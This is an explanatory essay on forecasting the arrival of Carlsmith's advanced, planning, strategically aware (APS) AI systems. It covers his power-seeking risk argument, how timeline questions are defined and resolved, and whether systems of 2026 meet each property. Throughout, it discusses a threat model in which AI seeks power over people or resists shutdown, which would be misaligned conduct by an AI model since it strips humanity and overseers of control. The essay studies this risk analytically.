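# Estimating When Advanced, Planning, Strategically Aware AI Will Arrive: From Definition to Yearly Probability

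## What it means to put a date on a kind of AI

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when a specified kind of AI system will arrive. A forecast usually gives the probability that such a system will exist, or could exist, by the end of a certain year. Researchers, forecasting websites and heads of AI companies publish these probabilities for many kinds of system, and their figures often differ because they are forecasting different systems.

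Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, needed a forecast of this sort for the first premise of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was asking whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity, which cannot happen until someone is able to build a system capable of it. He defined the relevant kind of system by three properties: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy; it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives; and it understands the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. He called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems and estimated a 65% probability that it would become "possible and financially feasible" to build them before 2070.

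Carlsmith's 65% is his own subjective forecast rather than a derived figure. Several investigations at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion informed it, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He could imagine going somewhat lower, though anything under about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". He chose 2070, which has no technical significance, because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live long enough to find out whether he was right.

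### From a premise to a number

A forecaster has to make several decisions to turn such a premise into a figure that other people can use. The forecaster has to set a threshold, which is the level of capability AI must reach, and then choose what counts as its arrival. That could be when a system that meets the threshold first becomes feasible, when someone builds it, when its maker announces it, or when people put it to work. Carlsmith chose feasibility, so his premise could come true even if every government banned APS systems and no company ever made one. His second premise covers whether anyone would have reason to build them.

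The choice can shift a date by years. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years before it could perform a job at a senior level, depending on the job, because some experience takes calendar time to acquire. He also says a common error in this field is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". Carlsmith's premise is about what could happen, which is a problem only if someone quotes its 65% as the chance that APS systems will be in use.

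Next, the forecaster has to turn the threshold into a question that a stranger could settle when the date arrives. Anthony (2016) posted such a question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probabilities. Because "parity" is vague, the question defines it with a test, and Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same wording for the test. In the test, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Carlsmith warned that his own premises were not precise enough for a prediction market. He encouraged others to make them more precise, but added that overly precise versions can leave out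 scenarios that matter.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the remaining steps. It surveyed machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the probability of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. To estimate probabilities for the other years, the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years of the survey and a 50% chance within 45.

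The last step, revising the forecast, has no natural end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it intends to update its forecasts regularly as evidence comes in. But a forecast can also change because the forecaster has changed what counts as the AI in question. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecasts transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her top-ranked reason was that she now pictured a lower threshold. She had once imagined a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, but had come to think that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. Part of the increase came from this change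 in threshold, but someone comparing only the two percentages would attribute all of it to new evidence about AI.

### Probability spread over years

Five terms recur throughout, and an ageing boiler illustrates each of them. A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a number, such as a householder's 80% confidence that the boiler will last the winter. Carlsmith's 65% is a credence, not an observed frequency. A cumulative probability is the chance that something has happened by the end of a given year. The chance that the boiler has failed by the end of its second winter, for example, includes the chance that it failed in its first, so a cumulative probability cannot fall from one year to the next.

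The annual hazard is the chance that the event happens in a particular year if it has not happened before, like the chance that a boiler still working after last winter fails this winter. People easily confuse it with the share of all cases that falls in that year. Suppose 20 of 100 boilers fail in the first winter and another 20 in the second. The cumulative probability of failure after two winters is 40%. The second winter's share is 20%, but its hazard is 25%, because only 80 boilers were still working when it began.

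The median year is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches one half. For the boiler, this is the winter by the end of which the chance that it has failed reaches one half. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, such as the chance of finding a plumber the same day if the boiler breaks down on a public holiday.

Carlsmith's 65% is a single point on a cumulative curve. He did not say how that probability divides among the years before 2070, so it is equally consistent with expecting APS systems around 2030 or around 2060.

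### What the number is for

Carlsmith's 65% for timing is the first of six premises in his argument, and he gave each later premise a probability conditional on those before it. He put 80% on there being strong incentives to build APS systems, and 40% on it being much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. He then put 65% on such systems seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% on this growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 95% on that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

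The last five figures multiply to about 8%. With those held fixed, someone who gives the timing premise only 10% gets an overall estimate below 1%, while someone certain of arrival before 2070 gets 8%. Changing the timing premise can therefore lower the estimate a great deal but raise it by only about half. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, an increase that a change in the timing premise alone could not have produced.

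Holding the other figures fixed is a simplification, because the conditional probabilities depend on when APS systems arrive as well as on whether they do. In explaining his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. A reader who expects APS systems within a decade should presumably raise the 40% as well. A single cumulative probability for 2070 does not show when the systems are likely to arrive.

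For people who must decide what to do before advanced AI arrives, the years just ahead matter most. Ord compares their position to that of a town beside a volcano whose experts disagree, some saying it could erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. One year leaves time only for an evacuation plan, while ten years is enough to build earthworks that divert the lava. The town needs both, and to divide its effort between them it needs to know how likely each case is, not only a best guess at the year of eruption.

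A median year does not show how widely a forecast is spread. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of early arrival. His threshold is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median year is 2030, which most listeners would hear as "in about four years". Yet he gives a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away. The single most likely year on his curve is 2028, but he thinks there is only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. He puts 28% on arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later terms. If the current term ends without arrival, the chance for the next term rises from 35% to about 49% (35/72).

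Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he puts the chance that it arrives in the next five years at about 20%. Another forecaster could share that median but put the chance at 2%, and the two should plan quite differently. Ord considers a book that needs five years to have any effect. On his figures, the risk of being too late removes about a fifth of the book's expected value, so a project with several times the impact of the alternatives is still worth starting. On Kokotajlo's figures, which concern a different threshold, the loss would be half or more.

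One commenter on Ord's essay accepts a wide spread of dates but disagrees with his practical conclusion. The commenter gives a roughly 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They argue that most people should concentrate on early arrival because the near future is easier to aim at, early arrival is more dangerous, and work done for early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work done for late arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. Ord and the commenter could agree on every probability and still disagree about where effort achieves most, though neither could make their case from a median date alone.

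### The outside estimates of 2021

Carlsmith compared his 65% with three outside estimates. The closest came from Cotra's 2020 model, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. The model extrapolates from the computing power of the human brain and from trends in machine learning. But the two estimates use different thresholds. Cotra's is defined by effects on the world, which she made concrete in an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as economic growth ten times faster. An APS system might exist in a laboratory for some time without affecting growth. A large collection of specialised systems might also transform the economy with no APS system among them, a possibility that Carlsmith took seriously when he discussed incentives.

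Sources also differ on which event the probabilities in Cotra's model refer to. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* treats her curve as roughly the probability that transformative AI is developed by a given year, though the report itself adds some nuance. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a later comparison of forecasts, lists the same model's results (about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100) as probabilities that the computing power required is attainable. This second reading is close to Carlsmith's "financially feasible", and under it a finished system might arrive some years later than the curve suggests.

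Carlsmith took two figures from Metaculus in mid-April 2021: a 54% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and a median of 2038 for the date when the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is publicly known. Parity here means success in the two-hour exam, which a machine might pass without pursuing any objective of its own or understanding what power over people would bring. The AGI question is probably the one that Metaculus now titles *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). *AI probability trees* argues that Carlsmith's figures are hard to compare with Metaculus forecasts because an APS system is much more advanced than the AGI described there. To get from the 54% to a figure for APS systems, one would have to judge how long after the exam they would follow. Forecasters have since raised the figure on Anthony's parity question to 96%, but drawing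 any conclusion about APS systems from it requires the same judgement.

The expert survey, conducted by Grace and colleagues in 2016, received 352 responses from researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. Carlsmith reported the median probability of HLMI by 2066 as above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was asked. For the full automation of labour, a logically similar milestone, he gave 3% and 10% respectively. He called the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and thought the specific numbers deserved little weight.

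HLMI is a more demanding threshold than APS in one respect, because it requires machines to beat humans at every task, whereas an APS system need only excel at some powerful ones. Any machines that met the HLMI standard would also have Carlsmith's advanced capability, so a coherent forecaster must consider advanced capability by 2066 at least as likely as HLMI by 2066. The survey's HLMI forecasts therefore give a rough floor for the probability of advanced capability by 2066, between 3% and 50% depending on which answers one trusts. The floor applies only to that property, because the survey's definition of HLMI does not mention agentic planning or strategic awareness.

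## The three properties that define the system

An APS system must have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness at the same time, so estimating when one will arrive requires knowing where each property begins. Carlsmith drew the boundaries loosely, which mattered little in 2021, when he thought every existing system lacked planning, awareness or both. The wording matters more by late 2026, because APS systems already exist under some readings of it.

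### Advanced capability

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on "some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world to anyone who performs them at a high level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it must be able to automate the tasks more or less fully. A tool that doubled a scientist's output but still needed the scientist to do the work would not qualify.

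He was looking for the level of capability at which people would have to take seriously the possibility that AI could disempower humanity by seeking power. He did not think this required human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. It does not strictly require generality either, as he pointed out to Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers of the report. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected that narrow systems, such as AI built for cyber defence, would help people keep a misbehaving APS system in check. But a system that only hacked could itself have advanced capability if it hacked better than any human.

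The words "today's world" tie the clause to 2021. Carlsmith explained this choice in his replies to another reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who had answered Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He wanted to allow for a future in which everyone has strengthened their defences by the time APS systems arrive, so that systems that would have been powerful in 2021 gain little power.

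Garfinkel worried about this clause because individual people mostly do not perform the tasks on Carlsmith's list. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software. An "AI system" that automated such work might be a loose network of thousands of separate models, closer to a corporation than to a mind. Garfinkel thought the study of institutions might be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology, and he suggested a definition that would exclude such networks. Carlsmith agreed that the abstraction might mislead. He gave the example of Google, which is in some sense an agent, but whose behaviour would often surprise anyone who predicted it by imagining a very large human. He was still reluctant to narrow the definition, because readers who expected AI to be modular might then conclude that none of his concerns applied.

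Whether networks count affects the forecast. If they do, arrival requires only that someone could assemble enough specialised systems to cover a whole task. Otherwise, it requires a more unified system, which may come later or never.

### Agentic planning

Agentic planning requires a system to choose plans by consulting a model of the world, and to carry them out to reach some objective. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by some criteria. An AI system can qualify without an explicit procedure of this kind if it comes close enough that people can predict its behaviour by assuming one. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, called this a very broad definition and noted that human cognition meets it, even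 though human cognition is probably not just a planning algorithm.

Carlsmith also said he was not assuming that the system's objectives are simple, long-term or constant, or that it has any before someone gives it a task. The system need not plan all the time, learn after training, or be able to do anything besides answer questions. Its parts may be systems that do not plan.

A thermostat doesn't meet this clause because it keeps a room at a set temperature without modeling the room or planning how to heat it. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, does meet it, because it learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. Carlsmith also counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars.

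He left two cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, follows complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not tell whether it does anything close to representing their long-term consequences. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict human-written text, might plan while producing its output, and the output alone may not show whether it does. A clearer case is a GPT-3-like model that is given the opening of a document promising an excellent business plan and writes the rest. If the model does not choose its words to promote an objective, it does not count as planning, however good the business plan is.

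In his longest objection, Garfinkel asked what follows from the fact that a system plans. He argued that learning from experience can produce any behaviour that planning can. For example, a chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without ever looking ahead. Planning makes it easier to reach a given level of skill when experience is scarce, but the capability clause already covers skill. He could see other reasons for singling out planning. For example, a would-be world conqueror who had to learn by trial and error would alarm everyone long before succeeding, whereas one who could rehearse in simulation might not.

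Carlsmith replied that he emphasised planning because a system that models the effects of its actions and understands what power would bring can notice reasons to seek power and act on them.

The two then found that they meant different things by the word. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith collected responses to his report, Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo. The full version uses tree search to explore possible continuations before choosing a move, and it chooses better with more time. Without tree search, the network produces a move in a single pass. Garfinkel thought that only the full version plans in the strict sense, since extra time would not improve the other's choice. He allowed that a network might do the equivalent of a search in one pass, but probably only if it had a huge number of layers.

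Carlsmith set a weaker requirement, that something like a simulation takes place and helps determine the output. To separate the two senses, he proposed a test in which a system gets the same problem twice, running its simulations and answering each time. "Ben-planning" requires that the system could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time, while "Joe-planning" does not. He conceded that Ben-planning is more dangerous in one respect, because a system capable of it can change its behaviour without new data. But he thought Joe-planning was enough for a system to discover that seeking power would serve its goals. Using the stricter sense can only make the arrival date later, since it excludes some systems that Carlsmith would count.

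Garfinkel also distrusted the word "objectives" because he thought it leads readers to imagine something single-minded. His counterexample was a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in. Carlsmith agreed that such a person is a strategically aware agentic planner. But the couch potato lacks superhuman ability at science or strategy, and Carlsmith was worried about systems that have all three properties.

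### Strategic awareness

The last property, strategic awareness, requires the system's planning models to be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping various forms of power over people and the physical world. Carlsmith acknowledged that this comes in degrees and offered two sample questions: what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to prevent people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could use its planning models to answer such questions about as well as a human can.

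AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lack it too, because they combine a limited map for choosing routes with short-range predictions of traffic, though he had not looked into them closely. A GPT-3-like system might learn a great deal about human power from its training text, but it would not qualify unless it used that knowledge to make plans.

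| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| MuZero | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | No | Yes | Probably not |
| AlphaStar | No | Unclear | No |
| GPT-3 | No | Unclear | Only if it plans with what it knows |
| Model that only writes out a business plan | Only if its plans beat the best humans' | No | No |

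Carlsmith himself gave the verdicts on planning, and on awareness for AlphaGo, self-driving cars and GPT-3. The other entries follow from his definitions. For instance, AlphaGo and MuZero beat the best human players but do not count as advanced, because skill at board games does not bring significant power.

Two reviewers found the awareness clause unclear. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wanted a more precise definition of strategic awareness. David Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a fuller explanation of agentic planning and asked how broad strategic awareness has to be. A trading program, for example, might plan its investments and correctly predict that more capital would let it move prices, but have a model of the world that leaves out its owners' ability to switch it off. Carlsmith mentions "different forms of power" without listing them, so it is unclear whether a program that models one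 form but not another would qualify.

One of the superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions) who later assessed the report found the definition of strategic awareness ambiguous, so they answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions. Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers, and the average probability of arrival by 2070 was 91.5%. Since neither forecast can exceed 100%, the lower one was at least 83%, and the choice of definition changed this forecaster's probability by at most 17 percentage points. The choice could matter much more for a 2030 forecast, because a system that met the weaker definition early might take years to meet the stronger one.

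### A deliberately low threshold

Garfinkel thought the three-part definition was inelegant and suggested requiring only that the system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. This single condition covers planning and awareness, and it requires the system to be capable enough to actually gain that power. Carlsmith objected that a system might have all three of his properties and still be unable to gain much power if the rest of the world had advanced as well. He also objected that Garfinkel's condition would include an oracle that worked out plans for seizing power but never used its plans in pursuit of anything, a kind of system he wanted to exclude.

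The first objection stems from a decision about what the threshold is for. It could be a sufficient condition for danger, met only by systems that could disempower humanity, or a necessary condition, met by every such system and by many that could not. Carlsmith chose to err on the side of "necessary". He had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both, and doubted that one exists. His definition therefore includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he asked readers to bear this in mind when assigning probabilities.

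That request matters for anyone who reuses his numbers. A lower threshold makes arrival by a given year more likely, but the systems that arrive may be weaker. Someone who raises the probability of the timing premise because the threshold is low should therefore consider lowering the probabilities of the later premises, which concern the damage such systems would do. Otherwise they would be estimating the timing for weaker systems but the damage for stronger ones.

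An anonymous reviewer of the report, an academic computer scientist, was also hesitant about the definition. This reviewer apparently gave arrival by 2070 a probability of over 99%, though the document leaves some doubt about whether the figure was instead over 0.99%. The higher figure would be easy to defend on a lenient reading of "some set of tasks".

Carlsmith considered a more precise definition, which is close to HLMI in Grace and colleagues' survey but requires machines to outdo human workers at roughly every task rather than every task. He chose not to use it because he thought AI could threaten humanity before reaching that level.

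### Which clauses the systems of late 2026 meet

Research mathematics provides the best case that AI already has advanced capability. OpenAI has announced advances on long-open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory that the best human researchers had tried and failed to solve, so AI has outperformed them on this kind of task. Whether that amounts to advanced capability depends on how one reads the clause. If a "set of tasks" can be as small as solving open problems that someone else has already stated, and "fully automate" means getting from the problem to a correct solution without help, then a system that solves such problems on its own meets the clause. A stricter reader will reply that Carlsmith wrote "scientific research", which also includes deciding which problems are worth solving, designing experiments and noticing when a result is wrong. The definition also concerns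 power, which a theorem rarely gives its discoverer, although an advance in cryptography might.

AI research is a harder test. It bears on power, and Carlsmith named it among the relevant domains in his replies to Aschenbrenner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is rapid progress on a central part of research, since day-to-day work consists largely of such choices, but matching a human researcher about two-thirds of the time falls short of outperforming the best researchers.

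AI's effect on the overall speed of research also suggests that the work still depends heavily on people. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. Full automation would presumably speed research up by far more than that. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) covers OpenAI's September account of how it uses AI to speed up its research, but a speedup does not by itself show that AI could do the work alone.

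How close programming is to full automation depends on how the task is defined. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, and The Next Web puts the share at 80%. Writing code at Anthropic is thus well on the way to full automation, but full automation is further off if the task includes deciding what the code should do.

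The planning clause is easier to satisfy. An agent that completes a long programming task has to break it into steps, try them and change course when one fails, and the natural way to predict its behaviour is to ask what would get the task done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions, meaning what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude's decisions also count as planning in Carlsmith's sense, which includes deciding how to reach an objective set by someone else. The finding is evidence against full automation, since people were still choosing the work.

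Recent systems also provide some of the evidence of planning that Garfinkel was looking for. In his review, he said the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better with more "time to think". OpenAI improved the scores of GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 models, on a test called ARC-AGI-3, partly by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. A system that does better because it can build on its earlier reasoning is improving its decisions without retraining, which looks like Ben-planning within a single run.

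Strategic awareness is the hardest clause to assess from this evidence, because neither a proof nor a success rate shows whether a system represents power over people. Current language models can discuss Carlsmith's two sample questions, probably about as well as most humans. The harder requirement is that they use this knowledge in planning. An agent that runs machine-learning experiments must use what it knows about computing power, at least in a modest way, to predict what a larger training run would achieve. It has no comparable reason in its ordinary work to consider what would happen if it resisted being switched off. These agents are strategically aware if the knowledge only has to be available to the planner and inform some of its plans. If the system must routinely weigh its own power over people, research results cannot show that they are.

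All three properties must also belong to the same system. This was a serious obstacle in 2021, because programs that planned well, such as AlphaGo, had no knowledge of the wider world, and the language models that had some did not clearly plan. Claude combines the two, as a general-purpose language model that also works as an agent. If every clause is read leniently, APS systems therefore already exist, and they are financially feasible because companies already build and run them. On that reading, the probability of the timing premise should be close to 100%. If the definition instead requires AI to take over an entire field, such as scientific research, and do it better than the best humans, APS systems do not yet exist. Carlsmith's preferred threshold, which covers roughly every task, is further away still.

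## Turning a definition into a question that can be settled

Two people could agree about everything AI can do in late 2026 and still disagree about whether APS systems have arrived, because they read Carlsmith's clauses differently. To settle such disputes in advance, a forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for later judging it true or false. These must specify which event counts as arrival, what evidence establishes it, who decides, and the deadline for arrival. They should also specify what forecasters are to assume about wars, bans and other events that could hold AI back.

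The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI. Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and he scores a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but that rule can't be applied to a prediction with no stated conditions. Lee contrasts this prediction with the work of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, which defined AGI as outperforming top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median year was 2050.

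Even a concrete task can be hard to score without a rule about what counts as evidence. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewing their own predictions could not easily tell whether an AI had yet organised a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. AI seemed to have all the component skills, but the forecaster knew of no case. One of the two AI models they consulted responded that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it.

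The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* avoids this difficulty because only an official declaration counts. A government that announced "superintelligence" without using the term AGI would not qualify, and neither would an official speaking in a personal capacity. Such a question is easy to settle, but a government might declare AGI for prestige or keep it secret for military advantage. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommends asking a set of questions whose strengths make up for one another's weaknesses.

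### Four tests for one system

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, each of which requires a single system to pass four tests. Both include a Turing test, in which judges talk with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. The wording of the easier question comes from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The wording of the harder one comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a prediction market.

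| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | 90% on average across questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, read from images | 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one answer each |
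| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast | 3 September 2027 | 15 April 2030 |

Both questions are still open. The first median is from the second half of 2026, when Metaculus forecasters put the middle half of their probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The second median is from late 2026 and comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

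Both sets of rules require a "unified" system, one that could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing the game. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together. A public demonstration settles either question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass. If anyone disputes the result of the weakly general question, its author and two experts he chooses vote on it. For the general question, such a committee can also decide without a demonstration or a statement.

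A system could pass either set of tests without being an APS system. Being good at school mathematics gives little power, and none of the eight tests requires understanding what power over people would make possible. Some forecasters also doubt that the harder set captures general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market, gives a 76% chance that its creator would not consider the system that settles the Metaculus question to be AGI.

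Developers' statements can also make the answer come out true too early. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a historical claim, not a report that Astra had passed a test, so it does not meet Metaculus's rule. If Brockman had said that Astra could pass all the tests on one of the lists, the outcome would have depended on whether people believed him.

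The weakly general question can also stay open long after the intended capability exists. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the management professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the question's four tests passed, with only the Atari game outstanding. However, he credited three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the rules require one system to pass every test. The SAT test also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more, and outsiders can rarely check.

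*On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the conversation test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, and notes that the prize the test relies on no longer runs. The weakly general question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would have won the prize. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, depended on the prize itself, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous".

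Copies of a question can also differ in their criteria. Manifold's text of the general question requires an average of 90% on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* copied from Metaculus in February 2026 includes only the average. A system that averages 90% but scores below 75% in one subject could therefore satisfy the copied version but not Manifold's text, though Manifold promises to follow the Metaculus criteria.

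### An adversarial Turing test

Some forecasters prefer a single hard test to a list. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation. The judges and human participants must all know the weaknesses of current AI systems and try to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, which means one person if there are five.

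Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, set the threshold at a third of the participants, or two out of five. Its definition also specifies a stronger opponent, a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. Samotsvety dates arrival to when someone develops a system capable of passing, while the Metaculus question resolves only when a credible report of a pass is published. If a company developed a capable system but had no interest in imitating people, it would meet only Samotsvety's criterion.

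Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable. For instance, it might answer too fast or know too much, neither of which would stop it from doing science. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* raised the opposite problem, that a system that passes might be too expensive to replace workers, or might pose no serious threat because it has no goals of its own.

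The group told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". This avoids silly edge cases, but each forecaster then has to supply part of the definition, and nobody can later score the forecasts strictly.

### A named judge

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Unlike a list of tests written in advance, a human judge can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, and can dismiss a system that passes every exam but fails at ordinary work.

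Forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI. An impressive demonstration might persuade him too early, or he might raise his standard as machines improve. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the tournament's probabilities for dates as late as 2100, when Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127. A question that extends that far needs a rule for replacing him, and forecasters then have to predict his replacement's opinion.

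Competent judges can also disagree about the same system. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Bauschard calls the same model "proto-AGI" because it has not shown robust human-level intelligence across real life or superiority at most economically valuable work. A question with Forrester as the named judge would have closed in September 2026, while the same question with Bauschard as judge would still be open.

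### A choice about staff

The AI Futures Project defines two of its thresholds by what a company would prefer if it had to choose. The leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly, when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

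These definitions are useful because they cover the whole job. An AI that wrote excellent code but could not find out what the code was supposed to do would be a poor substitute for a team of engineers, even if it scored well on programming tests. The project's forecasters had earlier used a "superhuman coder" threshold, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines partly by requiring the AI to complete its tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Speed is easier to measure, but a forecaster then has to justify a threshold of 30 times rather than 10.

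No company is likely to face either choice, since it can keep both its people and its AI. Outsiders have to infer the preference from indirect evidence, such as staff surveys. The preference also depends on more than skill. If engineers' salaries doubled, a company might come to prefer AI even if the AI hadn't improved. Engineers who have relied on AI for years may also have become slower without it, which makes AI look better by comparison.

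The answer could be "no" even if the AI were capable enough. A company might keep its researchers because it did not trust the AI to work unsupervised, and it would have more reason for distrust if the AI were strategically aware. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the Automated Coder as "full automation of coding", which is clearer but not quite equivalent, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers even if people were still better at some programming.

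In August 2026 the project defined TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), its threshold for broader capability, as AI "at least as good as" top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues described it as AI that is "better than" top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. A system that only equalled the experts would meet the August definition but not the November one.

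### Why planning and awareness are hard to test

An examiner can judge a proof or a piece of code without knowing how the system produced it. Planning and strategic awareness are harder to judge from output because they concern the process behind it. Garfinkel's chess program, for example, could make the same moves by habit as by looking ahead.

To tell planning from habit, an examiner has to change the situation and watch how the behaviour changes. A planner that learns its usual route is closed should find another, while a system acting from habit may carry on as before. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test, because a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The test measures the setup as well as the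 model, so a forecasting question that uses such a score has to specify the setup.

Bauschard also credits Astra with symbolic world modelling, meaning it represents its surroundings in explicit symbols. An examiner who could read and alter such a model would have unusually direct evidence of planning, because if altering the model changed the system's actions as expected, the system would be using it.

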